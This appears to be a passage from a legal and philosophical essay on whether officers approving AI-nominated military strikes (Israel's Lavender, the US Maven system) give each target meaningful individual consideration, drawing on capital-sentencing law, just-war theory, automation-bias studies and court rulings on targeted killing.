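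Acceptance of the decision is the hardest condition to defend. An officer might read the file properly, be free to refuse, and notice that Anton's brother may have been using the phone, yet approve the strike because he assumes the engineers allowed for shared phones. He would have everything he needed to decide, but would leave the decision to them. A colleague, however, might think of herself as a minor official with no real responsibility and still refuse every doubtful case because the rules tell her to. It is hard to see how her attitude harms Anton. Marshall's reasons support this view, since they mostly concern what jurors do with their doubts. The condition is therefore better understood as a requirement about conduct, that the approver resolve his doubts instead of passing them on. An army could partly check this by having him write down, in his own words, the fact that convinced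 him.

Whether an officer feels responsible is a separate matter from whether he is. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, Marcus worries that armies will use AI to disguise their moral responsibility. He points out that nobody would blame the dice if a commander rolled them to pick targets. In his view, the people who set the criteria and tolerate an error rate are responsible for the deaths that follow.

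Meeting these conditions makes proper consideration possible but does not guarantee a correct judgment. On August 29, 2021, American personnel followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, then hit it with a drone strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. They had hours of footage and could have decided not to strike. An Air Force inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias, as the personnel already suspected the driver of being a bomber and interpreted his actions accordingly.

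### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of fast approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They also said that staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10 percent misidentified, and that the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

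One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the target was male, because the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list was an obvious mistake. That check cannot catch a male civilian whom the software mistook for a fighter. If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were misidentified, though being marked did not necessarily mean being attacked.

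Approvals like these would fail the conditions of access and time. Whether they meet the condition of freedom is less clear, because Abraham's sources described superiors shouting for more targets but did not mention a ban on refusing one. On acceptance, the officer who spoke of 20 seconds said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." On this account, the important decision was made earlier, when someone looked at the sample and accepted its error rate for everyone on the list. That decision was about a category, and approving names because of it would come close to killing by a fixed rule.

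The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This last claim conflicts less with the officers' accounts than it seems to, because it describes the army's orders rather than what the officers did.

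The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Later that month, *The Guardian* reported on a recording of a 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a tool that starts from some known members of a group and finds the others. He also stressed that people make the decisions.

In December 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin of *The Washington Post* gave a more mixed account in *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war*. Her sources said the army had once required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. One soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. If so, some approvers had independent evidence about the person and others had only the machine's prediction. The army's approval records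 could show how common each practice was.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The American counterpart is Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. It is now a platform built by Palantir that combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, says it now takes in more than 179 data feeds. The system could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and about 5,000 a day afterward.

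Many targets are objects, such as missile launchers and radar sites, and an army cannot owe individual consideration to an empty launcher. The system can also process a target without the military striking it. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States made 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. At 5,000 targets a day, the system could process more than 13,500 in three days.

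The totals show how much time approvers would need to meet the time condition. The 30 minutes in the table is only an illustration of a serious review.

| | At 20 seconds each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 targets, Maven's reported daily capacity | 28 hours | 2,500 hours |
| 13,500 strikes, the reported total in Iran | 75 hours | 6,750 hours |
| 37,000 people, the number Lavender reportedly marked | 206 hours | 18,500 hours |

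Three officers on ten-hour shifts could spend 20 seconds on each target Maven produces in a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 250 officers. But nobody has to review a target that the army has no plan to attack. A hundred officers on the same shifts could have given half an hour to every strike in the Iran war with about a week's work in total. That is a lot of staff time, but it is feasible for a force as large as the American one, at least for strikes that planners know about in advance.

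Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was skeptical of the system at first but came around to it. He eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, reported by a journalist, and it concerns the stage before anyone authorizes a strike, so it does not show that a commander approved an attack without looking. But commanders rely on people like him. If the targeter accepted a target because the software had flagged it, and the commander approved it because the targeter had accepted it, then the strike was approved without either of them examining the evidence.

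The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that humans decide. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that they considered the target. The jurors in *Caldwell* also made the final decision at trial. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The military also revised its targeting doctrine in 2026, but doctrine sets out how officers should approve a target and is not evidence of how long they spend on one.

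Public figures on AI in the Iran war do not show what the software contributed to a particular strike. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces attacked more than 3,000 targets using intelligence gathered by Claude. That description, like "supported by Maven", could mean that the software proposed the target, summarized a report about it or plotted its position on a map.

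The strike that critics most often connect with AI hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Futurism reports that the US military carried it out and that it killed more than 175 students and staff. Marcus, writing the day after the strike, had no idea what had happened and doubted that the public would get a straight answer. In March 2026 it was still unknown whether AI had any part in choosing the target, so Minab cannot count as evidence for or against the use of AI. To judge the approval, an investigator would need to know who or what put the building on a list, what information the file contained about its current use, and whether the approver read it. An approver who did not read the file would have failed in the same way if a human analyst had proposed the school.

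Press.lv's *Проект Maven* recounts the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim in February 2024, during a night of 85 American strikes in Iraq and Syria. An official said that Maven's algorithms had helped to choose targets that night. The military later acknowledged that al-Rawi had probably died in the attack, but said it could not tell whether AI had played a part in that strike. Without a record of AI's part in each strike, a military cannot check whether its approvers are deferring to the software.

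### The Airwars count in Somalia

The only attempt to measure what happened to civilians after Maven arrived somewhere comes from Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published with The Intercept, examined Somalia, where Manson reports that American special forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. He compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts:

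| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before, out of an actual increase of 54. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small. If the strikes were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

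The rules changed at nearly the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Before then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm, and Shabibi has no comparison group, such as a region with the same new rules but without Maven. He concedes that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

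He claims only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and his figures support that. They are also not good evidence that the software caused the increase. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war but gave no figures for Somalia. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

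Even the number of deaths is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, a woman and a child killed on April 1, 2018. The change in the rules is more relevant to the four conditions than the death count, because an officer who no longer needs near certainty can read every file carefully, take full responsibility for his decision, and still approve strikes that his predecessor would have refused.

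Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software's role is better known. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost his right arm, and two friends who were driving him home died. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

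Finding a vehicle with software does not establish that the people in it are hostile. The commander had to judge that himself during a raid. If Barakat's account is right, the important question is what he knew about the vehicle besides its position.

### Deference in experiments

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations that tested how readily people follow a machine's advice. The more than 500 participants were not soldiers. They saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire a missile. They then received a robot's advice and could change their answer.

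The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification about 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in the other. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilian victims beforehand so that they would take the task seriously.

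These participants had seen each image for a moment and had nothing to check the robot against, so changing their minds was understandable. The experiment is most relevant to an approver who lacks access and time. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied people in a much better position. In that study, 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of 40 images. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

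The radiologists could see the underlying image, were free to disagree with the software and were used to taking responsibility for a diagnosis. Even so, when the software's advice was wrong, the most experienced of them misread more than half of the images. Reading a mammogram differs from reviewing a target file, and the advice was wrong more often than radiologists would expect from a working product. But the result suggests that giving an officer the file and the right to refuse may not be enough if he sees the software's answer first.

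One partial remedy would be to make the officer record his own view before he sees the score. Holbrook's participants gave way even after answering first, but the army would have a record of each disagreement and could send those cases to a second officer without telling her which opinion came from the machine.

### Lists that people made

Defenders of targeting software can reply, with plenty of evidence, that officers approved targets hastily long before it existed. In May 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that July that an officer had used an unsound method to locate the headquarters. Several people later reviewed the target, but they missed the error because their databases all lacked the embassy's new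 address.

The Intercept (2019) reported that Africa Command may have been counting all military-age men killed in its airstrikes as combatants, and that this had long been standard procedure in Afghanistan. A command that does this classifies people by age and sex alone, a cruder method than Lavender's, and will seldom discover its mistakes. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon investigation of the April 2018 strike in Somalia acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. The strike came after Maven's arrival, but it is not known whether the software played any part in it.

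The reply is correct that a human-made list does not guarantee that the target was considered. The four conditions apply to the approver whether a person or a machine proposed the target, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on an analyst's nomination has not considered the person either. But this is a reason to correct both practices, and it does not excuse the newer one.

When a classifier nominates Anton and the officer signs without reading, nobody has looked at the facts about him, whereas an analyst who spent two days building his file would have. Relying on analysts also keeps the list short. Ten analysts who each need two days per file produce 25 nominations in a five-day week, few enough for one officer to read. Because a classifier doesn't have this limit, the army has to limit the number of nominations itself.

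An army could design the software to slow its officers down. The screen could show the best evidence that Anton is a civilian before it shows his score, and it could disable the approval button until someone has opened the file. These features would slow the process, and Bot Mutiny notes that Maven's goals included finding more targets and shortening the time to strike.

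## Whether the reasons for the death-penalty rule apply to combatants

Suppose the approving officer has met every condition so far. She has read the file, had time to weigh it and was free to refuse, and the man it describes is a combatant. A capital jury that had found a defendant eligible for the death penalty would still have to decide whether he should die. The question is whether the officer must also make that decision about the combatant.

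Four targets are useful for testing whether the reasons for the death-penalty rule apply to combatants. A column of uniformed soldiers is advancing on a town. A nineteen-year-old conscript, drafted a month ago under threat of prison, is asleep in his barracks. An army cook is making breakfast at a base behind the front. Pavel, who commands a platoon in an armed group, is at home with his wife and children. He is a fighter, not strictly a combatant, but the usual view treats him like one. The proportionality rule protects his family whether or not those reasons apply to him.

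Death-penalty law has at least four reasons for considering each person individually before executing him. First, a punishment should fit what he deserves. Second, death is irrevocable, so mistakes must be rarer than with other punishments. Third, a prisoner is helpless, and the state can jail him instead. Fourth, the state owes every person consideration as a person.

### Desert and danger

Sandra Lockett's age and her minor part in the robbery mattered because a sentence should reflect what the defendant deserves. A soldier who kills enemy soldiers within the laws of war commits no crime, and his captors may not punish him for it. An attack on him isn't punishment either, so there is no sentence for his youth or clean record to reduce.

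Some other fact must justify killing a combatant. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that this fact is the danger he poses. *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (Blum 2010) quotes Walzer's view that a soldier, however blameless, has allowed himself "to be made into a dangerous man." Walzer discusses a story told by Robert Graves, a British officer in the First World War, who saw a German soldier taking a bath behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. Walzer is uncomfortable about such killings but thinks they are permissible.

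In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) also separates danger from guilt. He argues that soldiers may kill a conscript who feels only love as he drives a tank toward them, but may not kill a wicked hairdresser in an enemy city who supports his government's evil policies.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan also thinks responsibility matters. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that a soldier is liable to be killed only if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat. A person is liable to be killed if, because of what he has done or threatens to do, killing him would not wrong him. Liability differs from desert because killing a liable person is permissible only if it helps avert the threat, whereas a person can deserve punishment that does no further good. Soldiers who defend their country against aggression pose no unjust threat, so on McMahan's view the aggressors wrong every defender they kill.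 The aggressors' soldiers vary in responsibility, and the conscript is less responsible because of his youth and the threat of prison.

McMahan gives the best philosophical argument for treating combatants as individuals, but it does not lead to anything like a sentencing hearing before a strike. He accepts that the law cannot track individual liability in battle. No court rules on which side is just while the fighting continues, most soldiers believe they are in the right, and an attacker cannot see how far each enemy acted under coercion. A target file might help with coercion, since analysts may know that recruiters took a man at gunpoint, but it does not help with the other two obstacles. If the officer's side is the aggressor, she should not attack the conscript at all, however carefully she weighs his excuses.

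Blum accepts that danger is the usual reason for killing soldiers, but argues that status is too crude a measure of it. An attacker may destroy an object only if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. A soldier who guides visitors around a tank exhibition at the Smithsonian is a lawful target, even though the tank on display is not. She proposes a presumption that soldiers are dangerous, which would not hold when a soldier poses little or no threat because of his role, the time or the place. Modern armies already use surveillance to tell fighters from civilians, and she thinks they could also use it to tell threatening soldiers from harmless ones.

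Her argument is strongest about roles. An army cook is a lawful target, while a contractor's employee who cooks the same meals is probably not. Nagel would spare both, because they meet needs that soldiers have as human beings, whereas someone who drives a munitions truck adds to the threat. But this is an argument for a narrower category of targets, one that would exclude every cook and that a classifier could apply from a personnel list. Louisiana's narrower definition of murder did not make its death sentence any less automatic.

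Blum's case for the conscript depends on her argument about time. Walzer can say that a sleeping soldier will be dangerous tomorrow, and Blum answers that a child may also grow up to be dangerous. That comparison is weak, because the conscript's officers can send him to the front in the morning. Her better example is the rule that protects the crew of a disabled aircraft as they parachute down. Nobody may shoot them, even over their own territory, where they may soon return to the fight. But the descent lasts only a few minutes and is easy for an enemy to recognize, whereas a rule protecting sleeping soldiers would shield much of an army every night.

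Blum admits that her proposals would require more intelligence work, make violations harder to judge and put armies that followed them at a disadvantage. She would drop or revise them if they significantly raised the cost or risk of fighting effectively. She also rejects distinguishing conscripts from volunteers, since both can be equally threatening. Her test might spare a nineteen-year-old conscript because he is asleep and far from the fighting, but his age and lack of choice would be irrelevant.

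### What finality adds

Death in war is as final as an execution, so this reason seems to apply in full. But finality is mainly a reason to take care over the facts, as Rehnquist said in *Woodson*, and the officer has already identified the right man. Even after a correct verdict, a capital jury can wrongly condemn someone whose history should have saved him. If desert plays no part in war, the remaining mistake would be to kill a combatant unnecessarily.

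Wrongly sparing someone also has different consequences in the two settings. A murderer whom a jury wrongly spares goes to prison, but if an officer wrongly lets the column through, its soldiers may kill people in the town, and those deaths are just as irrevocable. The finality of killing is a reason to wait only when waiting risks little harm. The column may be in the town by noon, but Pavel will probably be at home again next week, so the officer has time to ask whether the army needs to kill him at all.

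### Helplessness and the duty to capture

The state can protect people from a death-row prisoner by keeping him in custody, but combatants in the field are not in their enemy's custody. Once they are captured, the law of war forbids killing them for having fought. This protection is stronger than a capital defendant's, and it depends on a fixed rule, so a captured soldier does not have to persuade anyone that he deserves to live.

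Lawyers disagree about whether attackers may kill enemies who are still free but easy to capture. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities. Under Part IX of the guidance, attackers may use no more force against anyone who has no protection from attack than is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. The ICRC expects this limit to matter little in large battles and more as the attacker gains control of the area.

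One of its examples resembles Pavel's case. An insurgent commander, unarmed and out of uniform, visits relatives in government-controlled territory. He remains a lawful target, but soldiers or police may be able to arrest him. The ICRC would not require them to take additional risks, or expose civilians to additional risks, to capture him.

Whether the army may strike Pavel under this rule depends on where his house is. The army should normally arrest him if the house is in a town it holds, two streets from a police station, but could strike if soldiers could reach the house only by helicopter and under fire. Israel's Supreme Court was stricter about such risks in a 2006 judgment on targeted killing. It told the army to prefer arrest where feasible unless the danger to soldiers was too great, which suggests that soldiers must accept some danger. But that judgment concerned civilians taking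 part in hostilities and, as Blum notes, relied on Israeli constitutional law. If the house is in a city that Pavel's group controls and no arrest is possible, none of these rules protects him.

Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, argues that Additional Protocol I contains a duty to capture. Article 35 forbids superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, which he argues covers manifestly unnecessary killing. He reads Article 41 as protecting combatants who are completely defenseless and at the enemy's mercy. In one of his examples, special forces secure a house, find an enemy commander in the shower with his back to them, and shoot him in the head even though they could easily seize him. In another, ten soldiers could overpower an unarmed enemy who will not give up without a struggle, but they shoot him because a prisoner would slow their return to camp.

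Critics attacked both the guidance and its drafting. Schmitt recounts in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that the ICRC had brought together about forty experts. Goodman reports that several of them had not expected a section on the use of force. Colonel Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, subtitled his critique "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect."

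Critics of a duty to capture rather than kill make two main legal objections. First, as Schmitt points out, Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to choose targets in a way that spares civilians, and no article requires the same for combatants. Second, many armies order their soldiers to capture where they can, but the critics regard these orders as policy, which a state may change when it likes. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) maintains that the law allows lethal force as a first resort against an identified enemy. *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (2013) accuses Goodman of a dangerous conflation of law and policy. Schmitt's reply to Goodman, *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), calls the duty a "purported obligation."

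Goodman answers that the critics cannot point to states that claim a right to kill unnecessarily. During the consultations, no expert said that a commander should kill unarmed enemies when he could clearly capture them without undue risk. This is good evidence of what decent soldiers do, but it doesn't show that they think the law requires it. Goodman also cites John Brennan, the White House counterterrorism adviser, who said in 2011 that the administration preferred to capture suspected terrorists whenever possible. Brennan called this preference a policy and said the reason for it was that prisoners provide information.

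The critics have the better legal argument about ordinary combat, because states wrote a duty to minimize harm to civilians and could have written one for combatants but did not. Goodman's argument is stronger for the man in the shower, who is effectively a prisoner, so protecting him would extend the existing rule on captured soldiers only slightly.

A duty to capture would matter most for targets on a list. Goodman suggests holding planners to a higher standard than soldiers who must decide in seconds. An officer who receives Pavel's file days ahead is a planner, and once she sends a missile, nobody will have a chance to arrest him. Goodman also worries about states that kill because detention is inconvenient. In one of his examples, leaders know that capturing a man would be easier than killing him but order him killed because holding him would harm diplomatic relations. Under Goodman's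 rule, the officer could not approve a strike on Pavel for that reason.

This duty would add a very limited selection stage to strike approval. The officer would ask whether soldiers or police could take Pavel alive, and the answer would depend on where his house is, what forces are nearby and whether he is armed. His childhood and his reasons for joining would be irrelevant. The Ohio statute in *Lockett* similarly restricted the sentencer to a short list of mitigating factors.

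### Consideration as a person

The remaining reason, respect for the individual, could apply outside criminal punishment. *Woodson* condemned treating people as a faceless mass, and an army can do that as easily as a court. But the respect owed to a defendant may depend on punishment more than it seems to. A death sentence expresses a judgment of the defendant, and it is insulting to judge a person without considering him as an individual. A soldier who fires at an advancing enemy is not judging the enemy's character.

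Nagel describes a kind of respect that can exist between enemies. It requires that something about the person justify hostility toward him, and that the attack be aimed at that. Firing a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades meets this requirement, but shooting his wife and children to distract him would not, even if it worked. Nagel tentatively connects the principle with what an attacker could say to his victim. A soldier with a bayonet can say, "It's either you or me," but nobody could offer the people of Hiroshima that kind of justification, because the bomb killed them to put pressure on their government.

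On this account, respect outside a courtroom does not require a review of someone's life. Nagel imagines a rescuer who leaves one person behind on a sinking ship to save several others. The rescuer can justify this to the person left behind without knowing anything about his character. Similarly, an officer who approves a strike on Pavel because Pavel commands a platoon has a reason that concerns Pavel and that Pavel would understand. An order to attack every confirmed fighter would also satisfy the principle, provided that each man really was attacked because of his part in the fighting.

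Some strikes on combatants would fail a test that requires the reasons for an attack to concern the danger the target presents. For example, the officer might approve an attack on the conscript because her superiors want 50 strikes by evening and his phone is the easiest to locate. He is a lawful target, but neither reason concerns the danger he presents. Nagel says that an attack which merely takes the easiest path to some goal has "the character of a purely bureaucratic operation." Software that ranks targets by convenience would encourage such attacks, even if it never misidentified a civilian as a soldier.

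The philosopher Larry May would also object to the standing order. In Blum's account, May treats the permission to kill soldiers as a presumption that attackers must test in each case against the threat the individual soldier poses. He therefore asks for more attention to the person than Nagel does, but he too is concerned with danger, not mitigation.

The table applies these positions to the four targets.

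| | Prevailing law | Blum's threat test | Nagel's principle | Duty to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing column | May attack | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| Sleeping conscript | May attack | Spare him if he poses no real threat | Unclear | Capture him if he is at the attackers' mercy |
| Army cook | May attack | Spare him | Spare him | Capture him if he is at the attackers' mercy |
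| Pavel at home | May attack | Depends on the threat he poses from there | May attack because of his part in the fighting | Arrest him if it adds no risk |

Nagel's answer on the conscript is unclear because he calls people innocent if they are "currently harmless" but also treats an armed force as a continuing threat. The conscript's age and the threat of prison carry no weight in any of the four positions.

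### Artillery and ambushes

The argument from respect seems too broad. If respect required individual consideration, nearly every killing in battle would be wrong, including those by riflemen who shoot at anyone in enemy uniform. Gunners fire at map coordinates and kill whoever is there. Soldiers lying in ambush shoot at the first truck that arrives, without asking how old the driver is or whether he wanted to join the army. Few people who accept war at all believe that this wrongs the driver.

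Nagel's principle is open to this objection because he also says that the target should be able to recognize the attack and see himself as its object, which a man killed in his sleep cannot do. Nagel raises the possibility that modern war is too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility, in which case his principle would in practice imply pacifism. A critic of AI-nominated strikes could accept that conclusion, but would then have no objection specific to the software.

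A better reply is that a list, unlike a barrage, picks out a particular person. Soldiers have felt this difference. Blum quotes the historian Drew Faust on Confederate troops in the American Civil War, who were dismayed by Union sharpshooters who shot men as they slept, ate or read. The troops were disturbed by "picking out and picking off a single man," though the practice was legal then and still is.

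The difference matters because it changes what the attacker can do. A gunner has no names and no time, so he cannot consider anyone in particular. An officer with Pavel's file can read about him and spare him without sparing anyone else, so she lacks the gunner's excuse for not considering him. But this does not settle which facts about him should count. Also, if naming a target created the duty to consider him individually, an army could escape that duty by knowing less, for instance by shelling the barracks without finding out who slept there.

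People also object to killings that don't target particular individuals. In February 1991, American aircraft attacked an Iraqi convoy retreating from Kuwait and killed hundreds of soldiers. The attack was lawful, but the pictures caused such an outcry that, according to Blum, American leaders soon had to end the campaign. Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch called the attack "senseless slaughter" of men in desperate flight. He objected because he thought the deaths were unnecessary, and that objection would apply even if the pilots had identified each soldier.

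Software weakens the reply further, because an officer who adds names by lowering a threshold doesn't single anyone out the way an analyst building a file on Pavel does. Her list is more like a barrage than a sharpshooter's choice. But the army still sends each missile to one man's house, so it can find out who lives there before it fires. The reply therefore supports a duty to read the file before approving a strike on a named person, but not a duty to weigh mercy.

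The other reply is that the reasons for protecting prisoners apply more strongly the closer an attacker comes to having the target in custody. This explains why artillery fire on the column is acceptable, since the gunners cannot arrest the column and can only stop it or let it through, and why shooting the man in the shower seems so much worse. It also does not reward an army for ignorance, because a planner who could have had Pavel arrested has the same choice whether she sends a missile or shells his street.

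This reply is stronger than the appeal to lists, because whether anyone needs to kill this person matters in both prisons and war. If capture is safe and easy, the officer has a strong moral reason to prefer it and, on Goodman's contested reading, a legal one. But if it is not, the argument about control gives her no reason to weigh the conscript's youth or Pavel's childhood.

Drones make control harder to judge. A crew may watch Pavel's house for a week, able to kill him at any moment without risk to themselves. The legal scholar Paul Kahn, whose work Blum discusses, argues that fighting without mutual risk becomes policing rather than war, and that in policing only the guilty should suffer injury. Yet the crew cannot arrest Pavel from the air, so their only control over him is the power to kill him. If they hold their fire, he may order an attack the next day. A week of watching gives the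 army time to confirm that he is the right target and to ask whether soldiers or police could reach the house. If neither can, sparing Pavel leaves him free to fight, whereas a jury that spares a murderer sends him to prison.

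## Where war already requires a finding about the individual, and how much procedure is due

An officer who knows that Pavel commands a platoon does not need to ask whether the law allows an attack on him. Armies that fight groups without uniforms often know much less, perhaps only a name, a phone and an address. The man who lives there could be a platoon commander or a pharmacist, and they have to find out which he is before they can lawfully attack him.

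Issacharoff and Pildes (2013), in *Targeted Warfare*, argue that fighting enemies who do not wear uniforms has changed what people expect of a legitimate attack. Status-based targeting was straightforward when soldiers fought in uniform. The American government still claimed to be at war with al-Qaeda, but away from active battlefields it had stopped treating every member of the enemy as a target. It targeted people for particular acts or roles, and so made what they call "quasi-adjudicative judgments" about individuals. Issacharoff and Pildes concede that the formal law of war did not yet fully reflect this change.

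Paul Kahn writes that in a traditional war "the enemy is always faceless" because nobody cares about his personal history (quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *The individuation of warfare?*, 2013). The justices in *Woodson* used "faceless" as a reproach. The change that Issacharoff and Pildes describe makes the army treat the enemy as an individual only in part. The army wants to know whether a man plans attacks, but not whether he had an unhappy childhood. In the terms of capital law, the new inquiry concerns eligibility.

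Armies have gone to great lengths to identify fighters who wear no uniform. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) cites an estimate that American forces collected biometric data on more than 1.1 million Afghans between 2004 and 2011, equivalent to about one in six men of fighting age. But in Pakistan the CIA also relied on less individual judgment, carrying out "signature strikes" on men whose names it did not know when their behavior fitted a pattern. A classifier combines the two methods by picking out a named person whose data fit a pattern.

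### Who counts as a fighter

Under article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat him as one. The United States never ratified the Protocol, and the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The department's lawyers thought the presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In July 2023 the department revised the manual, which now requires commanders to presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that he is a lawful target.

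Neither rule specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that only substantial doubt counts, and that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. In the second hypothetical city, where Anton, once flagged, was 48 percent likely to be a fighter, any version of the presumption should protect him. In the first city, where the figure was 85 percent, lawyers could disagree. Hardly any strike would be lawful if every remaining doubt protected a man, but if he were protected only when the probability was below half, an army could knowingly kill 49 civilians for every 51 fighters.

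A sensible reading would also consider what the attacker could still find out. A 15 percent chance that Anton is a civilian might be acceptable if he is about to fire a rocket and nobody can learn more in time. The same chance is much harder to accept if half an hour spent reading his file would settle the question, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target.

Lawyers also disagree about what makes someone a fighter. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC counts a person as a member of an armed group only if he has a "continuous combat function," a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of fighting. People who only cook, recruit or raise money for the group remain civilians. People who only make or smuggle its weapons do too, which is more controversial. The broader American test covers anyone formally or functionally part of the group, which officials can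 infer from signs such as whether the person takes orders from its leaders.

Critics of the ICRC's test object that it favors the side without uniforms, since an army's cook is a lawful target and an armed group's cook is not. Its defenders can answer that an attacker can recognize an enlisted cook, but nobody watching from the air can tell whether a man buying rice cooks for an armed group or for a restaurant. A test that made the group's cook a target would depend on that distinction and so would produce more mistakes.

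The choice of test changes the software's error rate. Suppose 85 of 100 flagged men belong to the group, but 25 of those 85 only cook, recruit or raise money. The software made 15 mistakes by the American test and 40 by the ICRC's. The people who label the training examples may therefore settle a legal question without realizing it. One of Yuval Abraham's sources on Lavender said its developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers in the training data. If so, a high score could mean that a man resembled the people on Hamas's payroll, many of whom did not fight.

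Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the person's legal status, and individuation. Individuation means establishing that the duty has been met for the actual person under attack. Software can do much of the gathering, but its score is an assessment of legal status only if the category it learned matches the legal one.

### What courts have required

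In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on the government's policy of killing suspected terrorists. The government had argued that they were "unlawful combatants" whom it could attack at any time. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel high court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*, the court rejected that category and held that suspects remain civilians, whom the army may attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

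The court read "direct part" broadly. A man who joins a terrorist organization and carries out a chain of attacks remains a lawful target during the short rests between them. Someone who sells the group food or medicine is not a lawful target. The court imposed conditions to limit the mistakes this broad reading might cause. The army needs well-founded information about the man's identity and activities, and must check carefully if there is doubt. It must arrest him instead where that is feasible. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After an attack on a civilian, independent investigators must examine whether the army identified the right man and how it carried out the strike.

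In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch concluded that customary law neither always forbids nor always permits targeted killing. The military must therefore examine each case beforehand, and investigators must examine it afterwards, subject to the court's scrutiny. This is an individualized determination, but mercy is not a factor in it.

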